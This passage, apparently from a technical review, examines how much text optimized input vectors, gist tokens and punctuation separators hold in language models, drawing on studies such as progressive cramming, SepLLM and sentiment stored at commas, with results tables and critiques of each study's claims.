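|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, least fully optimized runs | 99.07% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Earlier method, runs from an appendix | 99.72% | 4 | 1.3% |
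| Earlier method, main comparison | 99.96% | Fewer than 1 | 40.4% |
| Progressive cramming | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The near-zero scores come from searches that stopped with several early errors left, so they don't show the earlier method at its best. The 40.4% average has a standard deviation of 48.6 points, almost the largest possible for that average, so nearly every text must have come out either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

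The 100% in the last row did not hold when Tarasov and colleagues generated text from these vectors in the ordinary way, one token at a time. Llama-3.1-8B got only about 68% of the tokens right. The search processes the whole text at once, so the attention software adds up numbers in a different order than it does during generation, which changes the results very slightly. The search had stopped as soon as each correct token scored barely higher than the next most likely token, so a tiny change could reverse their order, and one wrong token near the start ruined the rest.

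Making generation use the same calculation as the search restored most of the lost tokens. The other remedy is to require each correct token to score clearly higher than any alternative. With a large enough margin and extra weight on the tokens that fell short, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced every text perfectly in ordinary generation, but the average text length fell to 700 tokens. For someone who can't control the generation software, 700 tokens is the better estimate of how much one vector holds.

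The point where the search fails isn't a fixed limit of the vector either. For SmolLM2-1.7B, writing the vector as Wz + b, with a separate W and b for each text, raised the average from 335 tokens to 957. The vector still had 2,048 numbers and the reader was the same, so only the search had improved.

Progressive cramming also shows which tokens are hard to store, because the software records how many steps each new one takes. Tokens that the model found hard to predict generally took more steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between prediction difficulty and number of steps was 0.59, where 1 would mean that both put the tokens in exactly the same order, and it was positive in all 50 texts. In the ferry notice, "passengers" should take very few steps, while "31" and "goose" should take many more. This fits the idea of a limit measured in bits and suggests why an unexpected detail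 is hard to keep even when there is room for it.

### Why the vectors disrupt other tasks

If a vector held a text in a form the model could use, putting it in front of that text should do no harm. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, and ARC-Easy, which has school science questions. They made a vector for each passage or question by progressive cramming and put it before the original text.

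| Model | HellaSwag, words only | HellaSwag, vector and words | ARC-Easy, words only | ARC-Easy, vector and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on HellaSwag, even though everything it needed was still in view. Imperfect copying can't be the cause, because the scores with vectors include only passages the model reproduced exactly under teacher forcing.

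The search may do this damage because its loss covers only the words of the text, not what the model predicts after the last word, where the answer to a HellaSwag question begins. A vector can therefore make the right words likely inside the passage but distort the model's predictions after that without raising the loss.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the model had to write its answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% normally and 62.7% with a random vector in the prompt, so an unfamiliar vector does little harm by itself. With a vector optimized for the five worked examples, it scored 48.1%. With one optimized for the examples and the question together, it gave no valid answers. The paper is unclear about whether the question also followed as ordinary text in that last test. If it didn't, the model may have begun reciting the prompt from its first word, because the vector was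 optimized to make it do that. The lack of valid answers would then be a poor measure of what the vector held.

To locate the damage, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in some of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Blocking a single early layer sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text but didn't lower its HellaSwag score. Blocking a single late layer had almost no effect on either, although the vector receives the most attention in the late layers.

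They then blocked several layers at once. When they started from the first layer and worked up, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after they had blocked only the first several layers, while copying got steadily worse. When they started from the last layer and worked down, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

The vector therefore has both its useful and its harmful effects in the early layers. The large share of attention it gets later seems to be a side effect. That share isn't unusual, since the vector received 38% of the attention on average in Llama-3.1-8B, while the marker that normally begins a text receives 71%.

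### How the reader limits capacity

Vectors of the same length can hold very different amounts of text, depending on the model that reads them. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated progressive cramming. The table shows the average number of tokens each version reproduced.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
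|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Llama-3.1-8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers with one layer, and 1,438 with all 32. The vector was the same size both times, so the extra capacity came from the model's additional layers.

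Tarasov and colleagues' table has exceptions to their claim that capacity always rises with depth and model size. SmolLM2-1.7B had a higher capacity with eight layers than with all 24, and at every depth it beat the larger SmolLM3-3B. The first exception may come from the retraining, which only the shortened models received. In another eight-layer version of SmolLM2-1.7B, made from its first four and last four layers, retraining raised the average capacity from 241 tokens to 429. A reader's training can evidently matter as much as its number of layers.

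Model width also has a large effect. Among SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers, those with input vectors of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers reproduced 42, 85 and 429 tokens respectively. A wider model also has a longer input vector, so this test doesn't separate the room in the vector from the model's ability to read it. But the number of tokens reproduced rose tenfold while the vector became only 3.6 times as long, so room alone doesn't explain the gain.

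### Reproducible and usable content

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that exact reconstruction can come from steering, in which the vector pushes the model into writing particular words without giving it anything it can use for another task. In an appendix, they replaced all of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers with random ones, keeping only its trained input vectors and output step, and could still find vectors that made it reproduce 148 tokens on average. A network with random layers can't understand the text, so exact copying doesn't require understanding.

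A vector that steers the reader to one particular text also stores information, though, because it must carry enough bits to distinguish that text from all others, however the reader uses them. If a reader can write "31 passengers" without access to the ferry notice, the number came from the vector. But the number is hard to retrieve without starting at "The ferry to Inverie" and writing out everything before it.

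A vector's content is reproducible if the reader can write it out, and usable if the reader can draw on it for something else, such as answering a question. There is good evidence that the content of optimized vectors is reproducible, but hardly any that it is usable. Sastre and Rosá couldn't get a model to use their vectors for anything except reconstruction, and they suspect that other uses would require training the reader.

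Tarasov and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they removed the words and gave SmolLM2-1.7B only the vector. Its HellaSwag score fell from 52.4% to 34.6% and its ARC-Easy score from 68.7% to 30.9%. Both scores are above the 25% expected from random guessing, but a model can often guess a plausible ending without the passage, and they report no score for the model with neither the words nor the vector.

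SmolLM2-1.7B also continued 16 texts past the point where the vector's content ended. A judge model rated 10 of the continuations relevant. But SmolLM2 had already written out the original words by then, so it could have taken the topic from those rather than from the vector.

These results are a good reason not to use copying as the only test of a slot. They don't establish Tarasov and colleagues' claim that an optimized vector encodes "nothing transferable", because the search rewarded only copying. When the researchers added a term that kept the model's hidden states close to those for the ordinary text, relevant continuations rose from 10 to 12 and copying was equally good. With 16 texts, the increase could be chance, but it suggests that the choice of target is part of the problem.

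The conclusion applies even less to ICAE, which is trained to produce useful responses as well as to copy, and to gist tokens, which are trained only to produce useful responses. Tests on prompts and instructions show directly that these slots hold usable content, though it is incomplete. The warning does apply to compressors trained only to copy, such as the one by Liu, Jia and colleagues, which made the model reading its output recite a text instead of following an instruction.

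Lack of raw space is a poor explanation for the losses described earlier at moderate compression ratios. Llama-3.1-8B can reproduce 700 tokens from one vector even under strict conditions, far more than ICAE or *xRAG* normally puts into one. However, *xRAG*'s reader is a different model, and a vector that has to support any question may need more room than one that only has to prompt the model to reproduce a text. How much more is unknown, because these searches measure only how much text a model can reproduce.

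Researchers could measure usable capacity by changing the target of the search. For each text, they would adjust a vector until a frozen reader could answer a hundred questions about it, then test the same vector on a hundred new questions, since it might have stored only the first set of answers. If vectors that passed both tests existed for texts like the ferry notice and a trained compressor still lost the goose, the compressor would be the cause. If even a long search found no such vectors, the reader would more likely be the limit.

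## Summaries that form at punctuation and other separators

Researchers create summary slots by training a model to work with the original text hidden. A model trained in the ordinary way can also gather information about a sentence at the full stop that ends it, without being trained to form a summary there.

Take the first sentence of the ferry notice, "The ferry to Inverie leaves Mallaig at 7.40 on Tuesdays." At the full stop, the model has to predict how the next sentence begins. The full stop itself gives few clues, so the attention steps bring in information from the earlier words, and the hidden state may come to represent something like the end of a sentence about a ferry timetable. The model also turns this state into keys and values that later tokens can attend to. If ℓₜ is the loss on the prediction made at position t, the total loss L depends on the state h at the full stop, position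 s, in two ways:

∂L/∂h = ∂ℓₛ/∂h + Σₜ ∂ℓₜ/∂h

where the sum runs over all positions after s. The first term rewards a state that helps to predict the next token, and the second rewards one that helps with anything later.

Neither term does much to reward copying a detail such as the departure time, because later tokens can still attend to "7.40" itself. But a property such as whether someone likes parties has to be computed from several words, and the model can do this once, at the end of the clause, for all later tokens to use. Separators should therefore be more likely to hold a mood or a topic than a departure time. This is a prediction from the training objective, and most experiments have looked only for moods and topics.

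The experiments also test different things. Removing a separator's state shows whether the model depends on it. Keeping only the separators shows whether they are enough. Decoding a separator's state shows what information is recoverable from it, whether or not the model normally uses that information.

### Heavy attention and attention sinks

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, plotted the attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed a mathematics word problem. Commas and full stops received much more attention than nouns and verbs. The researchers took this as a sign that the model compresses each stretch of text into the separator that ends it.

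A token may also get heavy attention because attention weights must add up to 1. When there is nothing relevant to attend to, models learn to put the weight on a token whose value adds little to the sum, called an attention sink. The clearest example is the marker at the beginning of a text, which gets most of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B. It can't hold a summary because it comes before every word of the text and can't attend to any of them.

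One partial remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. In an invented example, a comma with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 scores 0.07, while a noun with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 scores 0.2. The score measures how much a position adds to the sum, but not what the added information is about.

Worse performance after removing a separator doesn't prove that the separator held a summary either, because removing an attention sink also hurts performance. When Chen and colleagues dropped the first four tokens from the cache in StreamingLLM, perplexity on texts of 20,000 tokens rose from 8.9 to 10.9, although those tokens can hold almost nothing about the rest of the text.

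Two experiments can distinguish a summary from an attention sink. Researchers can replace the state at each comma with the average state of all commas, which keeps whatever commas have in common, including any role as a sink, and removes what is specific to the sentence. They can also swap in the state from a different sentence and check whether the model's answer changes to match that sentence.

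### Mood at a comma

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story breaks off at "John feels very". They measured the difference between the model's logits for "excited" and "nervous".

They then replaced the values at some positions with values from a story in which the feelings were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend to other positions instead.

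| Positions with swapped values | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase ("John hates parties,") | −75% |
| Words before the comma | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

Swapping the values at the comma had about as much effect as swapping those at all the words before it. An attention sink can't explain this, because the swap shifted the model's prediction of John's mood toward the other story.

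In another version, Tigges and colleagues ended each phrase with a full stop and added irrelevant sentences about hats after it. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the words before them when no text was added, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 added tokens. They conclude that the model relies more on summaries as distance grows. The ratio would also rise if the words' effect shrank and the full stops' effect stayed the same, though the full stops would still matter more in relative terms.

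The test on real text used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a direction u in the space of hidden states that separates positive from negative. In its simplest form, removing it from a state h means calculating

h′ = h − (h · u)u

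with u of length 1. Everything else in the state stays the same.

| Change to the model | Fall in the score difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Replace every comma's state with the average comma | 17% | 81% |
| Remove random directions at every token | Less than 1% | Over 99% |

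Tigges and colleagues write that commas account for nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction. That is true for accuracy, where commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, but by the score difference they account for only a quarter of the effect (18 out of 71).

Replacing the whole state at each comma with an average comma state hurt performance no more than removing one direction. This suggests that the commas contributed almost nothing to this task except how positive or negative the text was. Classifying a review requires only that information, so the test would not have detected a name or date stored at the same comma.

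The model stored mood at some words as well as at punctuation. In the party stories, some of this information went through the second mention of John's name and the word "feels". In a simpler film-review task, GPT-2 small relied on the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. Separators may just be convenient places to store information, since they come at the end of a phrase and have little meaning of their own to represent.

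### Moving a fact from one full stop to another

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether the state at a full stop carries a specific fact. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then took the state at the first full stop in one list, after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", and put it at the first full stop in another list, after "Dave is nice". If the model now answers that Ben is purple, the fact must have come through the full stop.

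The swap in layer 4 made DeepSeek's answer match the transplanted fact about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for swaps in other layers. The effect also peaked in layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was negligible in Gemma. Swapping the words of the sentence instead worked best in the earliest layers, and the effect fell sharply by layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. Information in these two models therefore seems to move from the words to the full stop over the first few layers. This result comes closest to showing that a separator can carry a name, although the sentences have only three words and the answer is one of three options.

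Chauhan and colleagues also set the states of the full stops and the question mark to zero in one test, and the states of everything else in another. The marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence than they seem that punctuation tokens summarize the facts in a prompt. In the model's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. Because the question comes at the end of the prompt, the model has probably computed the answer at the question mark by those layers, rather than a summary of the facts.

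Setting states to zero also has strange effects. When Chauhan and colleagues set the full stops to zero in layer 4, GPT-2 did well with only the question mark left, but did worse as they restored more of the other words. Restoring information shouldn't hurt a model that is working normally, so some of the failures probably come from the unnatural mixture of states, and the swaps are better evidence.

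Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their context lengths or because Gemma learned from a larger model. The difference could also come from how they trained the models. They updated all of GPT-2's weights on the task but trained only small LoRA matrices in the other two, so GPT-2 had more freedom to develop a shortcut through punctuation.

### Labels in worked examples

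In a prompt with worked examples, the label at the end of each example comes where a separator might and seems to do a similar job. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts with one example for each label, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". The models were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion.

Blocking the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' predictions a great deal. Blocking them in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking random words instead of the labels.

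They also tried keeping only the hidden states at the labels and at formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table gives accuracy averaged over four classification tasks.

| What the model receives | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States at labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Labels and formatting as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| States at formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
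| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |

For GPT-J, the stored states scored almost 15 points higher than the same words as plain text. The difference must come from what those positions had gathered from the reviews. But the best random set was only about three points behind the labels, so other positions can hold much of the same information. (Wang and colleagues picked that set because its answers agreed most with those from the full examples, which makes it a demanding baseline.)

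With the labels but not the formatting, the models tended to produce common words such as "the" instead of a label. Even with the formatting, the states only had to convey the possible labels and what kind of text each one fits. This is a weak test of how much detail they retain, and summary vectors passed the same test on news topics.

### Keeping only the separators

Chen and colleagues tested whether separators are enough for a model that was not trained to rely on them. In SepLLM, each token can attend to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators and the last n tokens. SepLLM drops all other tokens from the cache. They used nine types of separator, including full stops, commas and line breaks.

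The table shows results for an unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every version also keeps the first three tokens.

| What stays in the cache | GSM8K score | GSM8K, share of cache | MMLU score | MMLU, share of cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.8 | 100% | 65.7 | 100% |
| Separators and last 256 tokens | 77.2 | 47% | 64.7 | 45% |
| Every fourth token and last 256 | 72.7 | 49% | 62.9 | 53% |
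| Last 380 tokens | 70.9 | 48% | 63.4 | 53% |
| Last 256 tokens | 69.7 | 26% | 62.1 | 38% |

On both tests, keeping separators worked better than keeping the same number of tokens chosen by position, or keeping more recent text. The comparison with every fourth token is the most informative, because it shows that the benefit doesn't come just from keeping more of the distant text. It doesn't fully rule out that separators help by acting as attention sinks. Every version keeps the first three tokens, which are the usual sink, but separators may be additional sinks, and dropping them could disrupt the attention weights even if they held no content.

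The GSM8K score does not show that separators preserve numbers, because the model can probably read the numbers it needs as plain text. The prompt has eight worked examples followed by the problem to solve. The problem about clips and its full solution come to about 75 words, so a typical problem and the model's working should fit within the last 256 tokens, which the model reads directly. The separators only have to support whatever the model learns from the examples, and testing it without examples would show how much that is.

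Some separators mattered much more than others. Reducing the nine types to four lowered the score only from 77.2 to 76.7. Reducing them to two lowered it a further six points, to 70.7, although this cut the share of the cache in use only from 38% to 36%.

With longer texts, the benefit was consistent but small. Chen and colleagues gave SepLLM and StreamingLLM a cache of 324 tokens each and ran them on books joined into a text of 4 million tokens. SepLLM, which used 64 of its cache places for separators, had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 36.1 for StreamingLLM, a difference of about 0.09 bits per token.

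A better test of detail is to hide a sentence in a long text and ask for it. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM usually finds the sentence and StreamingLLM can't, and they conclude that separators hold the information even though the software has discarded the words. But the versions of SepLLM they used for this test kept full attention in some layers (the first two and last two with Llama-3-8B-Instruct). The hidden sentence's own keys and values were still available there, so the model may have read it directly. The test would need to use the separator mask in every layer to support the conclusion.

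Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, report a much worse result. They tested the training-free version of Chen and colleagues' method, which they call SepCache, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model scored 10 on recall with SepCache, compared with 100 when it had the full text. On questions about long documents, it scored 26.7 with SepCache, close to the 29.3 it scored with the full text. These results are consistent with separators keeping the gist of a text and losing its details. However, they don't state how much of the cache SepCache kept, so the low recall score could also come from keeping too little of it.

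### Training with the separator mask

Chen and colleagues also trained models with the mask in place, but those results provide little evidence about ordinary models. When the distant words are masked, a full stop works much like a gist token, except that it was already in the text.

They trained Pythia-160M this way from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. The table shows its accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model has to guess the last word of a passage.

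| Mask used in training | LAMBADA accuracy | Share of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 33.3% | 100% |
| First tokens and last 64 | 26.7% | 15% |
| The same, plus separators | 29.0% | 25% |
| Separators and last 128 tokens | 33.2% | 32% |

Adding separators raised accuracy by about two points. Adding another 64 tokens of nearby text raised it by four more and took up less of the cache than the separators did. Even after training, separators used cache space less efficiently than nearby text on this task. But the passages are short, so there was little distant text for the separators to summarize.

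An existing model needs little training to adapt. After 200 steps of fine-tuning with the mask, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.6 on GSM8K with 47% of the cache, compared with 77.3 for the original model. The original had no extra fine-tuning, so the comparison slightly favours SepLLM.

### Decoding a single state

None of these experiments recovers the words before a separator. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to do that. They take one token's hidden states from every layer, combine them into a single vector e and give it to a trainable copy of the original model, which has to reconstruct all the text before that token. The score for token i is the loss

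C = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e)

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens. On passages from Wikipedia, the loss was lowest for punctuation and for determiners such as "the", and highest for nouns. This held for models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

The result ranks tokens, but it doesn't show how much earlier wording a full stop retains. Unlike information gain, the score doesn't subtract what the decoder could guess without the state, and it doesn't separate names and numbers from predictable words. A slightly better idea of the topic would lower the loss on many words at once.

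"The" does as well as a full stop, which is also odd for a theory about separators, since "the" doesn't end anything. Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation, though Razzhigaev and colleagues didn't test it. After "the", the model has to predict a noun, which depends heavily on the subject of the text, so its state has to represent that subject. After a noun, the next word is often a preposition or a verb, which depends more on grammar.

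Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from prompts and measured accuracy. The four models they tested lost between 0.7 and 1.4 points on MMLU and between 2.9 and 5.1 points on BABILong, which scatters facts among long extracts from books. The researchers connect these losses to context stored at punctuation. But deleting a comma also removes its meaning and makes the text unlike what the model saw in training, so accuracy could fall even if the model stored no summary there. Testing the stored state would require leaving the comma in the text and changing only what the model holds there.

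A separator's state may contain as much information about the text that follows as about the text before it. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, separated by a double line break. They copied the activations at that line break, in every layer, into a model whose whole prompt was a start marker and a double line break. They then used sentence vectors to compare the paragraph this model wrote with the original second paragraph.

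Copying the last layer reveals the next word, so they also tested an empty prompt followed by the first one or two words of the original paragraph. A distance of 0 would mean the two paragraphs had the same vector.

| What the model starts from | Average distance from the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Double line break only | 0.97 |
| Line break and first word | 0.62 |
| Line break and first two words | 0.30 |
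| Copied line-break state | 0.21 |

The copied state was slightly more informative than the first two words. Those words often name the topic, so this is good evidence that the state contains the topic of the next paragraph, but not that it contains a detailed plan. In an informal test with more complex topics, the state held only part of the topic. For "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources and left out storage.

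The prompt had also named both topics in advance, so the line break may only have carried the part of the instruction that came next. Plain instructions with a hidden or undecided second topic would be a better test of planning. *ParaScopes*, a 2025 study of double line breaks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, uses a language model to judge how well a decoded paragraph matches the upcoming one, with entities and details as separate criteria. Distances between sentence vectors can't separate a match in entities or details from a match in topic.

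### Trained slots at the ends of sentences

Sentence-anchored gist tokens fall between trained slots and separators. Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov put one to eight new tokens after every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark, where natural separators already occur. The mask lets ordinary tokens attend only to their own sentence and to the gist tokens of all earlier sentences.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 4 billion tokens using only the next-token loss. They adjusted just the new tokens first, then the whole model. With four gist tokens per sentence, the average compression ratio on long texts was about 6:1. If the ratio is inversely proportional to the number of gist tokens, one per sentence would give about 24:1 and eight would give about 3:1.

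The first three columns of the table are from a reduced version of a long-text benchmark, with 100 examples per task. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag use short texts.

| Gist tokens per sentence | Recall | Learning from examples | Questions about long documents | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, original model | 100 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 59.2 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 28.2 | 36.5 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
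| 2 | 30 | 67.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 90 | 69.6 | 32.0 | 54.6 | 68.1 |
| 8 | 95 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 55.2 | 67.9 |

Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov say that two- to eightfold compression causes no significant loss of performance. Their table doesn't fully support this. Even with eight gist tokens, the model lost four points on ARC, and they list the gap among their limitations.

With one gist token per sentence, the model recalled almost nothing but answered questions about long documents nearly as well as with the full text. With four gist tokens per sentence, recall reached 90 and the answers got worse. The decline in the answers may be noise, as there were only 100 examples, but recall evidently requires far more detail than answering those questions does. The extra gist tokens may have improved recall by making it easier for the model to learn what to store. One gist token isn't necessarily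 too small for a sentence, because a single input vector can make the same base model reproduce about 1,000 tokens.

Placing slots by punctuation also makes the result depend on how people punctuate. In one task, each example was a question followed by a numbered label with no full stop, so the model compressed the label together with the next question. Adding a full stop after every label almost doubled the score.

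### Trained slots compared with separators

The table compares trained slots with separators in models trained without a separator mask. "By design" marks facts about how the models work. "Measured" means an experiment tested the property directly. "Inferred" means the property is a reasonable conclusion from training or indirect evidence. "Unknown" means there is neither a direct test nor enough evidence for a reasonable conclusion.

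| | Trained slots | Separators |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Right responses, copying or next-token prediction, depending on the kind (by design) | Next-token prediction (by design) |
| Access to the source | Only through the slots, apart from any nearby text (by design) | Earlier words stay available (by design) |
| Exact wording | Nearly perfect for ICAE on texts of up to 300 tokens, often poor in other designs (measured) | Probably little, given the objective and SepCache's low recall (inferred) |
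| Numbers | Partly kept, depending on training and ratio (measured) | Unknown |
| Names | Partly kept, depending on training and ratio (measured) | A name and a property from a three-word sentence in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, but not in Gemma (measured); longer texts unknown |
| Topic or mood | Usually kept (measured) | Mood of earlier text (measured); topic of earlier text (inferred) |
| Later text | Useful for predicting the next segment in AutoCompressors (measured); a plan for it unknown | Topic of the next paragraph in Gemma 2 9B (measured); details unknown |

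The gaps in the last column mostly reflect what researchers have tested. They have tested whether trained slots retain dates, identifiers and whole passages, but with separators they have usually tested for a mood, a label or a topic. A separator could hold a number such as "7.40", and tests for moods or topics would not detect it.

None of these studies compares trained slots and separators with the same reader and the same budget, so they give no good basis for ranking their capacity. Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov come closest, reporting a recall of 90 with four gist tokens per sentence and 10 with SepCache. But they tested the gist tokens in a 3-billion-weight model trained to use them and SepCache in an unmodified 8-billion-weight model, so the difference could come from the training, the models or the number of stored positions.

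A fair comparison would use three copies of one model, each keeping the same number of positions. The first would get no further training and keep only its separators, the second would be trained under a mask to use those separators, and the third would be trained to use gist tokens added in the same places. If the second and third recalled the same number of names and numbers and the first recalled few, the mask would matter more than the extra tokens.
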